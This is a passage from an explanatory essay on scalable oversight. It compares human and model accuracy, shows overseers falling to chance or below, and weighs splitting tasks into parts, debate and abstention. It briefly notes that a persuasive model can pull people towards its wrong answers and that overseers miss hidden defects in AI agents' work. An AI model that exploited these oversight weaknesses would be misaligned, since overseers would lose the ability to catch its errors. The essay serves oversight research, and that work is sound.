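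These figures imply that people were right on about 29% of the questions that the model got wrong and about 60% of those it got right. People's accuracy also fell where the model was unsure. On 122 questions with especially low model confidence, people working without help were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%. Difficulty was therefore largely shared, at least between this model and people without special expertise. (Many questions had more than two possible answers, so 29% is not necessarily below chance.)

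The exceptions were in tasks about deception. In one of these datasets, people noticed attempts at manipulation, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. People scored 83.3% and the model 81.7%, a difference of one item in 60.

The different strengths of people and models help only if someone can tell whose judgement to trust on each item. Always choosing the better judgement would have given about 78% accuracy. Xu and colleagues' best rule, which used the confidence of both the model and the people, scored 69.3%. This was only 0.4 points above the model alone, too small a gain for their study to confirm. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence gave no indication of whether it was right.

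### Overseers at chance and below it

The argument is also weaker if people merely guess on items that are too hard for them. An overseer who is right on 50% of the hard items disputes 45 of the system's 90 errors and 105 of its 210 correct answers, so 30% of the disputed answers are wrong, the same share as among all the hard items. These disputes waste effort but aren't misleading. Replacing the system's answers with guesses would still lower accuracy on the hard items from 70% to 50%.

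A small difference in accuracy around chance matters a lot, because extra votes help when accuracy is above chance and do harm when it is below. For extra votes to do no harm on hard items, the response curve would have to level off at one half or higher as items get harder. This would have to hold for each item separately, because an average accuracy of 50% can combine items at 80% with items at 20%.

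Measurements of human error are inconclusive. The error rate of the clinician who judged flawed medical answers could have been above or below 50%, while baseball umpires were usually wrong in a narrow strip outside the plate. The 37.5% accuracy in the experiment with GPT-3.5 is clearer evidence that people can do worse than chance. In that experiment, the conversations moved participants towards the model's wrong answers on average, though less strongly than towards its right ones. So people who would only guess on their own may do worse than chance after a persuasive system gives them its answer. A test of this reply therefore has to use answers from the system itself, preferably after it has been trained on human approval.

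### Making the judged item easier

Scalable oversight methods aim to change the item that a person has to judge. B may be unable to judge a claim about a 300-page contract but able to answer a question about what one clause says. A successful method would lower the difficulty of the item that reaches the overseer. Under the Rasch model, B's hard items would have to become about 1.0 logit easier for B to match the system's 70%, and about 1.6 logits easier for B to match A's 80%.

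Splitting an item into parts has a cost, because errors can add up. Suppose the verdict on a hard item is right only if B judges every part correctly, and that every part is as easy as B's easy items. With ten parts and independent errors, B reaches the right verdict

$$0.95^{10} = 0.60$$

of the time. To be right 80% of the time, B would need about 98% accuracy on each part. Debate may avoid this problem by having the debaters find the one part on which the dispute depends, so that a person judges only that part. Bowkis and colleagues think that splitting up a task is useful as long as every part is easier to judge than the whole, but say that nobody knows how far this holds for safety research. Some parts, such as how much one experiment should count as evidence, may remain questions on which experts disagree.

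Xu and colleagues had the model split each of the 122 low-confidence questions into about nine parts, answer them, and pass the parts it was unsure about to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required a web search. It didn't change on the deception tasks, where the model split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none of the parts addressed whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 42 points. Each figure comes from a small number of questions. On the long-text questions, the model passed only 0.5% of the parts to people, so most of the 25-point gain probably came from the model.

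In another version, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. But the gain was 17.4 points on questions the model got right and only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. An average over all items would make this method look successful, although it did little to help people catch the model's mistakes.

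Showing people arguments for both sides worked better by this standard. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, half of the participants read the model's arguments for each of the two answers before they talked to it. On the questions the model had got wrong, they were right more often than the other participants. This analysis was exploratory, and the overall difference in accuracy, 73% against 69%, was not significant.

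Earlier studies found that judges do better with a debate than with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. A real system would normally argue for its own best answer, which makes the single adviser harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten such an adviser. They also point out that researchers have not sufficiently measured how these methods perform as problems get harder, which the response curve would show.

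### Declining to judge

Overseers can decline to judge some items. If B judged none of the 300 hard items, the system's answers would stand and overall accuracy would be 91% instead of 83.5%. B would do no harm, but would also catch none of the system's 90 errors.

B would also have to know which items to decline. Suppose B declines 30% of the items at random. B's answers would then still replace the system's on about 210 of the 300 hard items, and accuracy on the hard items would be

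$$0.3 \times 0.70 + 0.7 \times 0.45 = 0.525$$

Abstention works only if people's confidence falls along with their accuracy as items get harder. In particular, their confidence has to be low on items where they do worse than chance.

Some evidence suggests that overseers' confidence does not fall on the items they are more likely to get wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw the work of AI agents. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but their success at finding defects varied substantially. They had done a lot of checking and saw no reason to doubt the result, but their tests and inspections had not produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. In Koriat's experiments, people's confidence followed the majority answer even on misleading items, where the majority is wrong. And the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers became more confident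 in its wrong answers after 20 minutes of research.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research questions, asks whether training would improve if developers gave more weight to ratings that people are confident about. It also asks whether people can learn how much time to spend on each judgement. Confidence weighting should help if people are less confident when they are wrong, but on misleading items, where people are confident in wrong answers, it would give those answers more weight.

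People already practise a kind of abstention when they work with an AI system. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 study, in which people helped by a model did better than either the model or people alone. In 399 attempts at factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer without examining it very critically. The message counts are weak evidence for this, because harder questions probably also lead to longer conversations. But if the explanation is correct, people and the model did well together because each could answer some questions that the other couldn't, and this advantage shrinks as models become able to answer more. People also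 wouldn't have overseen the model effectively on the questions they couldn't answer themselves.

In training, developers can leave out the items on which people abstain. Anthropic suggests training only on easy tasks with reliable labels when labels on hard tasks are likely to be systematically wrong, although experiments on this approach have had mixed results. People checking finished work can't leave items out, because somebody still has to decide whether to use the system's answer.
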